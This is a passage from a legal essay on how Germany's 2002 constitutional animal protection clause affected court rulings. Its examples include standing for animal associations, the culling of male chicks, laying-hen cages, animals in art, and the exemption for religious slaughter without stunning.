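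Two pending cases test how far association actions can go. In March 2026 an association in Lower Saxony sued the veterinary office in Vechta to make it stop a slaughterhouse from stunning pigs with carbon dioxide, which causes panic and breathlessness. EU law permits the method, and Lower Saxony's law, at least as it stood in early 2025, lets associations obtain only a declaration, so even a victory might not force the office to act. The Deutscher Tierschutzbund wants a court in Cologne to rule that Article 20a obliges the federal government to help fund animal shelters. Its case is weakened by the usual reading that nobody can sue for the fulfilment of a state objective such as Article 20a.

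### Advocates, commissioners and commissions

A state can appoint someone to speak for animals instead of opening the courts to private associations. From 1992 to 2010 the canton of Zurich had a lawyer who represented animals in criminal proceedings for cruelty. He could see the files and appeal if he thought a case had ended too leniently. Antoine Goetschel, the last to hold the post, became known far beyond Switzerland for a case he lost against an angler who had fought a pike for about ten minutes before landing it. In March 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected an initiative to give every canton such a lawyer, and Zurich abolished its own post at the end of that year.

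The Zurich advocate could correct the imbalance only in criminal cases. A scientist with a valid permit commits no crime, so the advocate could not challenge her experiment. Austria's ombudspersons for animal protection, one in each state, have a broader role because they are parties to administrative proceedings under the Animal Protection Act.

Germany has animal protection commissioners who cannot sue. Hesse has one, Saxony decided to appoint one too, and the federal government created a post of its own. The federal commissioner, Ariane Kari, sharply criticised the government's draft of a new Animal Protection Act (Carstens 2025), but she could not take the ministers to court.

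German law has also provided for commissions on animal experiments since 1986. They advise the authority on applications before it grants a permit, when their advice can still benefit the animals. A third of their members come from lists proposed by animal protection organisations, but scientists, doctors and vets hold the majority. The authority need not follow a commission's advice, and members who disagree with a permit cannot challenge it. In Zurich, by contrast, the commission on animal experiments could appeal against permits, which is how the dispute over research on macaques reached the courts.

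### Seals and piglets as claimants

Some lawyers have tried naming the animals themselves as claimants. In 1988 a virus killed thousands of seals in the North Sea. Environmental groups suspected that pollution had weakened the seals, and sued in their name against permits for disposing of waste at sea. The Hamburg Administrative Court rejected the case without examining the permits, because seals cannot be a party to a case under section 61 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. That section allows only people, legal persons such as companies, associations that can hold rights and, in some states, public authorities.

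PETA tried again in 2019, this time at the Constitutional Court and on behalf of all male piglets on German fattening farms. The Animal Protection Act allowed farmers to castrate piglets under eight days old without an anaesthetic until the end of 2020. The complaint also attacked a regulation that lets trained laypeople carry out the operation with the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. Jasper Mührel sets out the argument in Verfassungsblog's *Standing for Piglets* (2021):

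1. Legal personhood is a construction of the law. Since the law can extend it to companies, it can also extend it to animals.
2. The law already recognises that animals have interests and a value of their own. The Civil Code, for instance, states that they are not things.
3. The official reasons for the 2002 amendment mention an *Anspruch*, a claim or entitlement, of animals to protection from suffering.
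4. Under Article 19 of the Basic Law, legal persons have fundamental rights as far as the nature of each right permits. Piglets can feel pain, so the right to physical integrity fits them.

PETA also claimed a violation of human dignity by analogy. On 14 May 2021 a chamber of the court refused to accept the complaint and gave no reasons, as the law allows. The judges may have thought piglets cannot hold fundamental rights, or that PETA could not represent them. They may also have seen no need to rule on a permission that had expired four months earlier, although the isoflurane regulation was still in force. Mührel is surprised that they saw no question of general constitutional importance, since the court had never decided whether non-human beings can have fundamental rights.

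PETA's argument is weakest at its third step. Parliament added animals to Article 20a, among the state objectives, and did not change the catalogue of fundamental rights. One word in the official reasons is little evidence that Parliament meant to create new rights-holders.

The case against the castration rule itself was much stronger. When parliament was about to extend the deadline from 2018 to 2020, Bülte (2018) argued in an expert opinion that Article 20a guarantees an ethical minimum. He also argued that the burden of justification is reversed when a law makes the animals' interests give way completely. The federal chamber of veterinary surgeons also saw signs that the extension was unconstitutional, according to the Deutsches Tierärzteblatt (2019). Mührel notes that other countries were already using less painful methods. Parliament extended the deadline anyway, and no court ever examined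 whether the extension was constitutional.

### Rights in Ecuador and Basel

Ecuador's constitution of 2008 gives rights to nature and lets any person call on the authorities to enforce them. In 2022 the country's Constitutional Court had to decide whether these rights cover an individual animal. Estrellita was a woolly monkey that a librarian, Ana Beatriz Burbano, had kept at home for 18 years. In 2019 officials seized her, because private people may not keep wild animals, and took her to a zoo, where she died within weeks. Burbano did not know Estrellita had died when she applied for habeas corpus, a remedy against unlawful detention, to get her back.

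The court held that animals are part of nature and that individual wild animals therefore have rights, including the right to exist and to behave freely according to their kind. These rights differ by species, and the court interpreted them in light of natural relations such as that between predator and prey, so they do not forbid people to eat meat. It found that the officials had violated Estrellita's rights by moving her without considering her particular situation, and that taking her from the forest and keeping her in a house had also violated them. The court ordered the environment ministry to write rules for such cases and the legislature to work on a law on animal rights.

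In the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt, the organisation Sentience Politics collected signatures for an initiative to give non-human primates a right to life and to physical and mental integrity in the cantonal constitution. The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid, but the Federal Supreme Court allowed it in September 2020. The judges reasoned that cantons may go beyond the federal catalogue of fundamental rights, and that the initiative proposed separate rights for primates rather than extending human rights to animals. The rights would have bound only cantonal and municipal bodies, so they would not have applied directly to Basel's zoo and drug companies, which are private. In February 2022 about three quarters of the voters rejected the proposal.

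### Protected value or right

Haupt and Mührel draw different conclusions from the standing problem. Haupt thinks animal protection already has practical effects as a constitutional value, even without rights for animals, because judges and officials must now weigh it against fundamental rights. A law allowing associations to sue would, in Haupt's view, supply most of what is missing. Mührel thinks the law will go on neglecting animals as long as only humans hold rights, because a violation without a human victim hardly ever reaches a court. He wants a constitutional amendment that recognises rights of nature or extends fundamental rights to other beings, with associations, lawyers or commissioners as guardians.

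Animals' interests can prevail in court even though animals hold no rights. Verniers found that German courts have consistently put animals before artistic freedom since 2002. In such disputes the state takes the animal's side by banning a performance or punishing the artist, so the court has both interests before it.

The turkey case is different because the veterinary office sided with the farmer. When the association sued, Article 20a had protected individual animals for fifteen years, but it had not led the office to act. Once the association could sue, the existing Animal Protection Act was enough to win the case. This supports Haupt's view, but only in states that have a law on association actions, which half of the German states lack.

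Mührel's argument is strongest where parliament permits the harm, as it did with piglet castration. Associations can sue authorities but cannot challenge statutes. Under a state objective, the Constitutional Court reviews only whether parliament has clearly failed in its duty. If piglets had a right to physical integrity, parliament would have to justify each part of the infringement under the proportionality test, including why no milder method would do. Even so, a single state government could have requested abstract review of the castration rule, so the lack of a judgment was also a political choice.

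Even if animals have rights, a person must still go to court for them, and that person may want something different from what the animal wants. Burbano wanted her monkey back, but the court found that life in her house had violated the monkey's rights. PETA appointed itself to speak for the piglets. The guardians Mührel proposes would have the same discretion to decide what an animal wants, although a court could supervise them. Animals' rights can also be narrow, as they were in the Basel proposal.

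Verniers discusses a solution between the two, a constitutional right of every human being that animals "are treated with respect". Belgium's right to a healthy environment works in a similar way, and litigants have used it to stop the state from weakening environmental law. The legal scholar Janneke Vink objects that such a right disguises a duty to animals as a benefit to humans, whereas a state objective openly makes animals the beneficiaries. She has a fair point about candour, but it does not help anyone get into court. Belgium nevertheless put its 2024 animal clause among the policy objectives rather than beside the right to a healthy environment. In Germany, a citizen with such a right could have challenged the castration rule in her own name, though she would still have had to persuade the Constitutional Court that the rule affected her personally.

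## What Germany's animal protection clause changed in court

Few people can sue on an animal's behalf, but courts have cited Article 20a in many disputes that breeders, scientists and artists brought for their own reasons. To find out what difference this made, Verniers searched dejure.org, a database of German case law, for decisions linked to Article 20a that also contained the word *Tier* (animal). She found more than 500 up to October 2019. She reviewed them over three months, concentrating on the highest courts, and added rulings that legal scholars had discussed.

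The figure of 500 decisions overstates the clause's role, because some concern the protection of species, and in others, including tax cases, a party mentioned the clause but the court did not rely on it. Verniers gives no figure for how often Article 20a changed the outcome. She sorts the decisions by the right at stake and concludes that the clause brought only marginal changes. In her view, it made a difference in cases on artistic and teaching freedom but hardly any in cases on freedom of religion and research, and it did not change intensive farming or hunting.

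Searching for decisions that cite Article 20a does not show how judges would have ruled without it. Verniers suggests that the clause led to stricter enforcement. She points to the many bans on keeping animals that courts have confirmed, but she has no figures from before 2002 for comparison. Her better evidence is the handful of older cases that she compares with newer ones.

The clause's effect is hard to isolate in cases about freedom of occupation, because statutes could limit that freedom long before the clause was added in 2002. In 2006 the Federal Administrative Court upheld the ban on training dogs with electric collars and cited Article 20a. A year later the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that required all hoof technicians to hold a farrier's certificate, although it accepted animal protection as the rule's aim. Lower courts overturned bans on using garra fish in beauty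 salons because the fish suffer so little. Verniers thinks the results in this field would probably have been the same under the Animal Protection Act alone.

### Who judges an experiment

A researcher in Hesse wanted to study how rats gain weight on the antipsychotic drug clozapine. The authority refused him a permit because it considered the experiment neither indispensable nor ethically justifiable. He sued, arguing that officials could check only whether he had given a scientific justification, and that they had to grant the permit because he had given one.

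The Giessen Administrative Court ruled against the researcher in August 2003, according to DRZE's *Proceedings before Giessen Administrative Court*. It held that officials could examine a researcher's reasons for themselves, and it agreed with their conclusion about this experiment. It reasoned in part that the new state objective "inevitably" affected how to interpret the Animal Protection Act. In June 2004 the state's higher administrative court refused him permission to appeal.

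Without the clause the researcher would probably have won, because in 1994 the Berlin court in the case over the plan to sew newborn monkeys' eyes shut had limited officials to checking formal criteria. But Article 20a was only one of the Giessen court's grounds, so a court that wanted to allow a fuller review might have done so without the amendment.

Verniers doubts that the change lasted. In the dispute over macaque research in Bremen, the courts held that an authority must grant a permit if the experiment meets the statutory conditions, which she sees as a return to the situation before 2002. These rulings are easier to reconcile with the change than she suggests, because officials can have the power to examine whether an experiment is ethically justifiable without having the power to refuse a justifiable one.

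Verniers cites a pilot study by Roman Kolar, published three years after the amendment, which found that the authorities had taken no substantial measures in response. In a considerable number of cases, nobody had assessed whether the research aim justified the experiment.

The teaching cases are weaker evidence of the clause's effect than Verniers suggests. In 1995 the Giessen court allowed a Marburg professor to keep using rats in a zoology course, where students studied how the small intestine absorbs food in anaesthetised animals and then killed them. In 2018 the Cologne Administrative Court rejected standard teaching experiments on mice because students could watch films of them instead. Verniers attributes the different outcomes to Article 20a, but the Giessen judges had also accepted that a film could convey the facts about digestion. The professor won because he wanted to teach his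 students how to work with laboratory animals, which a film cannot do. A professor with the same aim might still win today, although a judge would now have to weigh that aim against the protection of the rats.

### Hens and a hearing that came too late

The 2010 ruling on laying hens is the one in which the Constitutional Court itself found a violation of Article 20a. Verniers describes the court's 1999 ruling against the old regulation on caged hens as a victory of farmers' occupational freedom over animal protection. But according to *Provisions on keeping laying hens unconstitutional* (2010), the court's press release on the later case, the judges in 1999 had found that the cages gave hens too little space to satisfy the Animal Protection Act. The court had therefore ruled in the hens' favour without a constitutional clause on animal protection.

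In February 2002 the government replaced the old rules and allowed hens to be kept only in barns and aviaries. In 2006 it wanted to add rules on keeping pigs, but the Bundesrat would approve them only if cages for hens were allowed again, this time as "small colonies" with standards above the EU minimum. The government was short of time because the European Court of Justice had ruled against Germany in 2005 for failing to implement directives on pigs.

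The Animal Protection Act required the ministry to hear the Animal Welfare Commission, an expert advisory body, before issuing such rules. The government sent the draft to the European Commission in April 2006, and the cabinet approved it in early May. The Animal Welfare Commission discussed the rules on 29 May. According to a Bundestag paper, it could by then do little more than suggest improvements and ask for a report within two years.

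The state of Rhineland-Palatinate asked the Constitutional Court to review the regulation, and in October 2010 the court found it unconstitutional on two grounds:

1. Under Article 80 of the Basic Law, a ministry may issue regulations only within the limits of the statute that empowers it. Here the statute required a genuine hearing, in which the advice could still affect the decision, and the government had held one for form's sake.
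2. Once parliament has created a procedure specifically to produce better rules for animals, a ministry that ignores the procedure violates Article 20a as well as the statute.

The regulation would have been unconstitutional even without the animal protection clause, because it breached Article 80. The clause made the breach of the statute a breach of the duty to protect animals as well, which might matter in a case where the procedural error alone did not make a regulation unconstitutional. The court gave the government until 31 March 2012 to reform the rules.

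Two other readings of the ruling go further than the court's reasoning supports. Verniers takes it to confirm that the state may not lower the existing level of protection for animals. Yet she notes that the judges saw no need to decide whether small colonies were good enough for hens. The government could have consulted the Commission first and then reintroduced the same cages without violating anything the court laid down in 2010. The sociologist Erin Evans, whom Verniers cites, suspects the real cause of the ruling was the 1999 EU directive that obliged Germany to abolish the old cages by 2012. But the small colonies exceeded the directive's minimum standards, so EU law gave the judges no reason to reject them.

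### Sexual acts with animals

Since July 2013 the Animal Protection Act has banned people from using an animal for sexual acts, or training it or making it available for sexual acts by others, if this forces the animal into behaviour unnatural for its species. Offenders risk a fine of up to 25,000 euros. Such acts had been legal since 1969, according to The Independent.

Two people who felt sexually attracted to animals challenged the ban on sexual acts with animals before the Constitutional Court. They argued that its wording was too vague and that it violated their right to sexual self-determination, which German courts derive from the free development of the personality in Article 2 together with human dignity. A chamber of three judges rejected the complaint in December 2015 in a short decision, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Verfassungsmäßigkeit des bußgeldbewehrten Verbots sexueller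 Handlungen mit Tieren* (2015).

On vagueness, the judges held that "forcing" means physical violence or something comparable. On self-determination, they held that protecting animals from forced sexual acts is a legitimate aim with constitutional rank under Article 20a. They found the ban proportionate because it applied only where someone forced the animal, and because parliament had chosen an administrative fine instead of a criminal penalty, which let the authorities drop minor cases.

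The ban would probably have survived without Article 20a. An overriding public interest can limit sexual self-determination outside the innermost core of private life. The same court had also accepted animal protection as a legitimate aim in the Muslim butcher's case, before the amendment.

The ruling also protects animals less than the ban's wording might suggest, because it leaves out acts without violence or comparable coercion. In *Strafrechtlicher Tierschutz*, Frick (2025) relies on Article 20a to argue that parliament should make sexual acts with animals a crime again. He considers it absurd to argue that the animal took part voluntarily, since it can neither consent nor refuse. However, a criminal ban that did not require force would need a new weighing against fundamental rights, because the judges treated the mild penalty and narrow wording as reasons why the present rule is proportionate.

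### Animals in art

Freedom of art has no limitation clause, so Article 20a should matter most in cases involving artists. Before 2002, courts had not settled whether animal protection could limit this freedom. In one case, a performance artist put a canary into an egg substance to mark the fortieth anniversary of the Federal Republic. A court in Kassel accepted that the bird was in distress, could not fly and felt pain, but ruled in 1990 that freedom of art prevailed over the Animal Protection Act.

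A year earlier, a court in Cologne had ruled against an artist who beheaded a chicken to draw attention to human rights violations. The court needed a constitutional value to weigh against his artistic freedom, and it used the moral law, which Article 2 names as a limit on the free development of the personality. In the court's view, a person who kills a defenceless animal calls humanity into question. Haupt considers the decision constitutionally very doubtful because the Basic Law did not yet mention animals.

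Since the amendment, courts no longer need this detour. Verniers lists decisions from Berlin in 2009 and 2012 and from Lower Saxony in 2014, all of which gave animal protection priority over artistic freedom. Some of these artists might have lost under the old law, as the one in Cologne did. But the canary's owner could hardly rely on the Kassel ruling today, because its legal premise no longer holds.

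Authorities can also take smaller steps against art. When a German museum exhibited a Damien Hirst work in which flies die, the veterinary office considered it a breach of the Animal Protection Act and warned the museum.

### "Reasonable cause" and 45 million chicks

Germany's Animal Protection Act prohibits causing an animal pain, suffering or harm without a reasonable cause. The legality of almost everything people do to animals in Germany depends on what "reasonable cause" means. The most important ruling on the term since 2002 concerns chicks.

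Male chicks from breeds kept for eggs lay none and put on little meat. German hatcheries killed about 45 million of them in 2012, shortly after hatching. In 2013 a public prosecutor in Münster concluded that this was a crime, but dropped the case because the hatchery operator could not have known that it was. The government of North Rhine-Westphalia then told local authorities to ban the practice. One hatchery, which killed some 200,000 male chicks a year, sued.

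The administrative court in Minden annulled the order against killing male chicks because it thought parliament would have to enact such a ban. In 2016, fourteen years after the animal protection clause in Article 20a took effect, the higher administrative court in Münster agreed with the result for a different reason. It held that the Animal Welfare Act could in principle support a ban, but that rearing the chicks made no economic sense and this was a reasonable cause for killing them.

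The Federal Administrative Court's *The killing of male chicks will only remain permissible for a transitional* (2019) contains a summary of the final ruling and an English translation. The judges reasoned as follows:

- Killing a chick harms it, because the Act protects an animal's life as well as its well-being.
- A cause is reasonable only if it serves a legitimate human interest that outweighs the animal's interest in the circumstances. Low costs are such an interest, but a practice is not reasonable merely because it makes economic sense.
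- "Reasonable cause" is an open term, and judges have to interpret it in light of Article 20a, because parliament added animals to the constitution to make the rules that protect them more effective.
- Hatcheries know from the outset that they will kill the male chicks, and so treat their lives as having no value at all. This cannot be the outcome of a balance between human and animal interests.

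The interest in high-yielding hens was therefore not a reasonable cause in itself, but the hatchery still won. The state had accepted the practice for decades, and by the time of the 2016 ruling it was foreseeable that hatcheries would soon be able to determine a chick's sex inside the egg. An immediate ban would have forced them to start rearing male chicks and then change their operations again shortly afterwards. The court considered avoiding this double conversion a reasonable cause for continuing the practice temporarily.

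Animal protection groups were bitter about the judgment. The Tierschutzverein für Berlin's *Geld zählt mehr als Tierleben* (2019) called it a black day for animal protection. The complaint has some merit, since the cost of converting twice is an economic interest, and the court set no date after which it would no longer count. Parliament later set the date through a government bill that built on the judgment, and Germany has banned the killing of male chicks since January 2022.

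The court may have been able to reach its ruling under the old Act alone, without Article 20a. Before the ruling, the Tierschutzbeauftragte der Länder, the animal protection commissioners of the German states, pointed out that a Frankfurt court had held as early as 1984 that economic grounds alone were not a reasonable cause. The Act also protects animals' lives, and the defendant authority told the court that Austria was the only other EU state with a comparable rule.

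But hatcheries had kept killing male chicks for decades after the Frankfurt decision. The Federal Administrative Court explained that people used to give animal protection less weight, and that the amendment gave the court a legal reason to stop deferring to that practice. In *Wirtschaftliches Interesse kein vernünftiger Grund für Kükentöten* (2019), the commissioners welcomed the finding that courts may have to redo a balance struck before the amendment. The hatchery argued that the Act requires only a sound and understandable reason, not a comprehensive weighing, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's full German judgment, *Untersagung des Tötens männlicher Küken* (2019). The federal government's representative in the case thought that only parliament could forbid the killing. Without the clause, one of these arguments might well have prevailed, although the hatchery would have won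 its own case either way.

The reasoning also affects laboratories. Wagenknecht, Eusemann and Schwedhelm explain that German law, unlike that of other EU states, requires a reasonable cause for killing "surplus" laboratory animals, which are bred but not used in research. Casper and Gerritsen (2024), in *Die Tötung „überzähliger Tiere“ im Lichte des Staatsziels Tierschutz*, object to the word "surplus" because it makes the animals sound worthless before anyone has weighed their interests. Like the hatcheries, breeders know that they will produce animals nobody will use. A laboratory can reply that it cannot breed the animals it needs without producing others, and that its aim is research, which the Basic Law protects more strongly than the egg trade.

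## Religious slaughter in Germany before and after the 2002 amendment

Parliament added animals to Article 20a a few months after the Constitutional Court ruled for a Muslim butcher. Verniers nevertheless concluded that the clause had the least effect in disputes about religious slaughter, where one would expect it to matter most. Part of the reason is the history of the rule that animals must be stunned before slaughter, which the German state first imposed nationwide to hurt a minority.

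### From the 1933 law to the 1986 exemption

At the beginning of the twentieth century, Jewish butchers could slaughter by their own rites in large parts of Germany. After the Nazis came to power, one state after another banned the practice, and a national law of 21 April 1933 made stunning compulsory for all warm-blooded animals except in emergency slaughter. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, later found that the law's aim had been to offend Jews' religious feelings and customs. The American broadcaster PRI (2013) reports that kosher butchers went out of business overnight. The propaganda film *The Eternal Jew* used scenes of Jewish slaughter to portray Jews as brutal, and praised Hitler for the law.

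The present Animal Protection Act requires butchers to stun animals before slaughter, much as the law of 1933 did. Such a rule can serve to spare animals pain or to harass a religious minority, and only the first aim is legitimate under the proportionality test. The most important difference between the two laws is that the present one has an exemption for believers.

After the war, the authorities usually tacitly tolerated slaughter without stunning. Parliament first regulated the matter for the whole country in August 1986, when it added section 4a to the Animal Protection Act. This section lets an authority permit such slaughter only as far as necessary to meet the needs of members of a religious group whose "mandatory provisions" either prescribe it or forbid them to eat other meat.

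The legal affairs committee of the Bundestag asked for the word "mandatory", but the committee that drafted the text at first refused. It argued that officials would then have to interpret religious rules, which it considered unacceptable in a state that is neutral towards religion. The Bundesrat wanted to allow permits only where the slaughter was itself a religious act. The final compromise contained the word "mandatory", and the legislative materials named both Jewish and Islamic dietary laws as reasons for the exemption. Parliament thus told officials to grant permits to Muslims, but not how to recognise a mandatory rule in a religion whose scholars disagree.

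### How Muslims lost access to the exemption in 1995

On 15 June 1995 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against an applicant who wanted to supply Muslim customers with meat from unstunned animals. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. A religious group must be clearly distinct from the outside and able to impose binding rules on its members. The customers of a butcher's shop do not form such a group, so the court looked at Sunni Islam.
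2. The group must have definite rules that it regards as mandatory, and the state must be able to establish this objectively. It is not enough that individual believers feel bound.
3. The lower court had found that neither Sunni Islam nor Islam in general forbids believers to eat the meat of stunned animals, and the Federal Administrative Court had to accept this finding.
4. Refusing the permit does not interfere with freedom of religion, because nobody forces the customers to eat meat that their faith forbids. They can eat vegetables or fish, or buy meat from countries that allow slaughter without stunning.

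The first two steps set conditions that suit a religion with a central authority that can speak for all its members. Muslims had little chance of meeting them, however firmly they held their beliefs. The fourth step is also weak on animal protection grounds, because a customer who switches to imported meat only moves the slaughter abroad.

The ruling soon affected the butcher in Hesse. According to German History Intersections' *Federal Constitutional Court Decision Regarding Animal Slaughter as a Religious Practice* (2002), he had taken over his father's shop in 1990 and slaughtered on the premises under veterinary supervision. He held permits until September 1995, after which the authorities refused every application. The courts in Hesse dismissed his case, citing the 1995 ruling. He thought it right that Jewish butchers still received permits, but complained that he was refused them even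 though his convictions about stunning were the same.

The Federal Administrative Court abandoned part of its position in November 2000. It held that a religious group could be any group united by a common religious conviction, including one within Islam that differs from other Islamic groups. By then the butcher's complaint was before the Constitutional Court.

### The right the butcher could rely on

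In case 1 BvR 1783/99, the butcher, who had lived in Germany for twenty years and had an unlimited residence permit, asked the Constitutional Court to treat him as a German so that Article 12 of the Basic Law would protect his occupation. The judges refused and relied instead on Article 2, strengthened by freedom of religion in Article 4. They regarded the case as mainly about his work, since he wanted to slaughter primarily for his customers and only secondarily for himself. But he also believed that his faith required him to slaughter in this way, and the judges had to consider this when they examined whether the statute was proportionate.

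His nationality mattered less than this reasoning suggests. On 18 January 2002, three days after the judgment, the Constitutional Court rejected the 1995 interpretation again, this time under Article 12 together with Article 4. In both decisions, the judges could leave open whether a statute can limit freedom of religion, because they treated slaughter for customers as an occupation with a religious side rather than as an act of worship. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, most scholars disagree with that classification, pointing to the religious motives and the connection with the Muslim Feast of Sacrifice and the Jewish Passover.

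### What the Constitutional Court weighed

The stunning rule could be suitable and necessary only if stunning spares animals pain. The Deutscher Tierschutzbund told the judges that slaughter without stunning causes more and stronger pain, while other experts doubted that the difference was considerable. The Federal Constitutional Court cited a 1978 overview on sheep and calves as an example of such doubts. The court deferred to parliament's assessment partly because a 1979 European convention and a 1993 EU directive rested on the same assumption as the German rule.

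Because the judges accepted parliament's assumption about stunning, they did not have to rule on the science, but they also had no measure of how much stunning benefits the animal. They therefore could not weigh a specific amount of pain against the butcher's livelihood. In the animals' favor, they counted the high importance that the population attaches to animal protection and parliament's decision to treat animals as fellow creatures that feel pain.

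The judges weighed animal protection against the interests of two groups. Without an exemption, devout Muslims could no longer work as butchers in Germany, and their customers would have to give up a common food. The judges did not accept imported meat as a solution, because buyers who do not know the butcher cannot be sure that he followed Islamic rules. This contradicted the Federal Administrative Court, which in 1995 had considered it reasonable to expect customers to go without meat from German butchers.

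The judges then looked at how consistently parliament insisted on stunning. The Animal Protection Act forbids making animals suffer only where there is no reasonable cause, and it allows several kinds of killing without stunning. Butchers may omit it in an emergency, and the government can exempt poultry by regulation. Hunters and people carrying out permitted pest control may also kill without stunning if they cause no more pain than is unavoidable. The judges concluded that parliament was willing to depart from stunning for practical reasons or because of tradition and social acceptance, and that it would therefore be one-sided to refuse any exception to people whose reasons the Basic Law protects as a fundamental right.

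An obvious reply to this argument is that a hunter cannot stun a deer before shooting it, and nobody can stun sewer rats one by one, whereas a butcher has the animal in front of him and the equipment within reach. The exceptions for hunting and pest control are therefore no evidence that parliament thought lightly of avoidable pain, but they do show that it did not treat stunning as an absolute requirement, which was all the judges needed to show. Parliament also allows hunting even though society could do without most of it, as it could do without halal meat from unstunned animals.

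### Why a statement of belief is enough

The judges upheld section 4a. They found that a general duty to stun, combined with permits for believers, was a fair compromise because the state could supervise the slaughter and attach conditions. It could choose suitable premises and equipment, and discourage slaughter at home, where untrained people can cause particularly severe suffering. But the compromise worked only if Muslims could obtain permits. Under the 1995 interpretation, the exemption would be useless to them and therefore unconstitutional.

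To preserve the exemption, the Constitutional Court interpreted its two key terms more broadly. It adopted the Federal Administrative Court's newer definition of a religious group and held that officials and judges must ask whether the rule is mandatory for the applicant's own group, which may be a small group of Sunnis. The applicant must state "in a substantiated and understandable manner" that the group's common conviction requires meat from unstunned animals. Once he has done so, the state may not judge whether the conviction is right.

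The main objection was that Islam makes allowances for believers who live among people with other customs. An expert opinion from Al-Azhar University in Cairo mentioned that Muslims may eat other meat, and the Central Council of Muslims in Germany replied that this applied only in emergencies. The judges thought officials should not decide this question. A religion may relax a rule for people in distress and still regard it as binding, and the state cannot cite the exception to declare that the rule does not exist.

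This standard leaves officials few means of exposing an applicant who invents a religious conviction for commercial reasons. But officials who tested whether the doctrine was correct would have to choose between rival Islamic scholars, which the drafters of 1986 had feared.

The Constitutional Court unanimously overturned the earlier decisions and sent the case back to the administrative court in Giessen without granting the butcher his permit. *The Constitutional Court's "Traditional Slaughter" Decision* (2002), a note in the German Law Journal, quotes press reports in which Künast, the agriculture minister, called the decision "a victory for animal welfare". The Central Council of Muslims also welcomed it, as a step towards integration.

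### The test case for the new clause

Article 20a changed on 1 August 2002, while the butcher's case was still pending. Much of the press and many politicians believed the new clause was meant to correct the January judgment. If so, it should have done so in this case. Some early decisions were in line with that view. Verniers lists five rulings between November 2002 and July 2003 in which courts in North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse confirmed that authorities could refuse permits.

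The Giessen court granted the butcher an exemption in part, and the case then went to Hesse's higher administrative court in Kassel, which ruled on 24 November 2004. The Kassel judges decided that the Constitutional Court's judgment no longer bound them where it rested on the assumption that animal protection was a public interest below constitutional rank. They nevertheless kept the broad definition of a religious group, because parliament had created the exemption for Jews and Muslims and had left it untouched in the two years since the amendment. In their view, courts could depart from parliament's purpose only if the exemption was evidently unconstitutional, and the judges saw no sign that it was.

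The Kassel judges raised the standard of proof because animal protection now carried more weight. The applicant had to identify a religious rule from which the ban on stunning followed. He also had to show that a substantial group interpreted the rule this way, considered it binding and lived by it. The butcher submitted sworn statements from customers that they had bought only meat from unstunned animals and would buy it from him in future.

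The Federal Administrative Court decided the next appeal on 23 November 2006, in case 3 C 30.05. It agreed that the exemption had survived, and gave these reasons:

- The amendment had changed the question. Earlier, judges had asked whether refusing an exemption went too far in limiting the believer's rights. Now they also had to ask whether granting one was compatible with the protection of animals.
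- The amendment had raised the rank of animal protection, but had not placed it above other constitutional guarantees such as freedom of religion.
- Section 4a already served both interests, since parliament wanted to protect the rights of devout Jews and Muslims without giving up the ethical protection of animals.
- If courts set stricter conditions, Muslims could not obtain permits, and the exemption would fail for people whom parliament had expressly wanted to include. Only parliament could strike such a new balance.

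For the same reason the Federal Administrative Court did not adopt Kassel's stricter standard of proof. The requirements changed as follows over eleven years:

| Ruling | Whose rules count | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Administrative Court, 1995 | Sunni Islam or Islam as a whole | An objectively established ban on eating meat from stunned animals |
| Federal Constitutional Court, 2002 | Any group with a common religious conviction | A substantiated and understandable account of the conviction |
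| Higher administrative court in Kassel, 2004 | As in 2002 | A religious rule, a substantial group that reads it as a ban on stunning, and members who live by it |
| Federal Administrative Court, 2006 | As in 2002, but the group must share more than its view of slaughter | As in 2002 |

Critics of the 2006 ruling rightly note that Article 20a is addressed to courts as well as to parliament, so judges cannot simply wait for new legislation. They are also right that the history of section 4a is ambiguous, because the bodies involved in 1986 disagreed about what "mandatory" should mean. Some scholars think the courts should have weighed the two interests again and considered whether customers could make do with imported meat or rely on the exceptions Islam makes for Muslims abroad. This might have led to the same result as in 1995.

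Still, the judges had the better argument on the exemption itself. Although "mandatory" was unclear, the 1986 legislative materials plainly named Muslims as beneficiaries, and a court that excludes almost all of them is rewriting the statute. The rule that a substantiated statement suffices follows from the state's neutrality towards religion, which the amendment did not change, so it does not depend on how much weight animal protection receives. Kassel's second and third requirements are compatible with neutrality, since a judge can examine how many people hold a belief and whether they live by it. The first requirement is more doubtful because it requires a judge to decide what follows from a religious text.

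The 2006 ruling disappointed people who had expected the clause to end slaughter without stunning. Three days later, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation, criticised the judges in a press release, *Ritual slaughter legal?* (2006), for letting freedom of religion undermine animal protection. A month after the ruling, Bavaria's higher administrative court followed it.

### What authorities may still require

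Section 4a limits a permit to what the religious group needs, so an authority may ask how the number of animals relates to the number of people who will eat them. The authority can also restrict the permit to certain premises and equipment, impose conditions on transport and on how workers restrain the animals, and check the slaughterer's skill and character.

The town of Gerlingen in Baden-Württemberg lists what an application for an exemption must contain. Applicants must describe the religious rules and the course of the slaughter, and state the kind and number of animals, the place, the period and the tools. They must also explain how they will comply with animal protection law, and declare that they will pass the meat on only to people whose religion obliges them to eat such meat. Muslim butchers and religious communities may apply, and so may non-Muslim butchers, because the exemption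 exists for those who eat the meat.

The government's catalogue of public services lists much the same requirements. According to FIM-Portal's *Ausnahmegenehmigung zum betäubungslosen Schlachten beantragen ("Schächten")*, the slaughterer may have to show officials that he knows and has mastered the slaughter regulation. A second entry, FIM-Portal's *Schlachtung ohne Betäubung*, also lists the date and hour of the slaughter and proof that the meat will reach the intended group.

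The declaration about customers goes further than the 2002 judgment, in which the Constitutional Court stressed the trust between the butcher and his customers but did not order him to sell only to believers. Officials can still base the declaration on the statute, because a butcher who sold the meat in an ordinary supermarket would be slaughtering more animals without stunning than the group needs.

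Authorities can also offer reversible stunning to believers who accept it. The German slaughter regulation, the *Tierschutz-Schlachtverordnung* (2012), lets them temporarily allow electrical stunning with a current of only two seconds and, for cattle over six months old, without a current through the heart. According to *Nachfragen zur Antwort der Landesregierung auf die Kleine Anfrage zur schriftlichen Beantwortung* (2018), in kleineAnfragen's collection of parliamentary documents, the government of Lower Saxony considers this method compatible with animal protection because a properly stunned animal feels nothing until it is dead. The method would not have helped the butcher in Hesse, who objected to stunning as such.

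### Whether the amendment made permits harder to get

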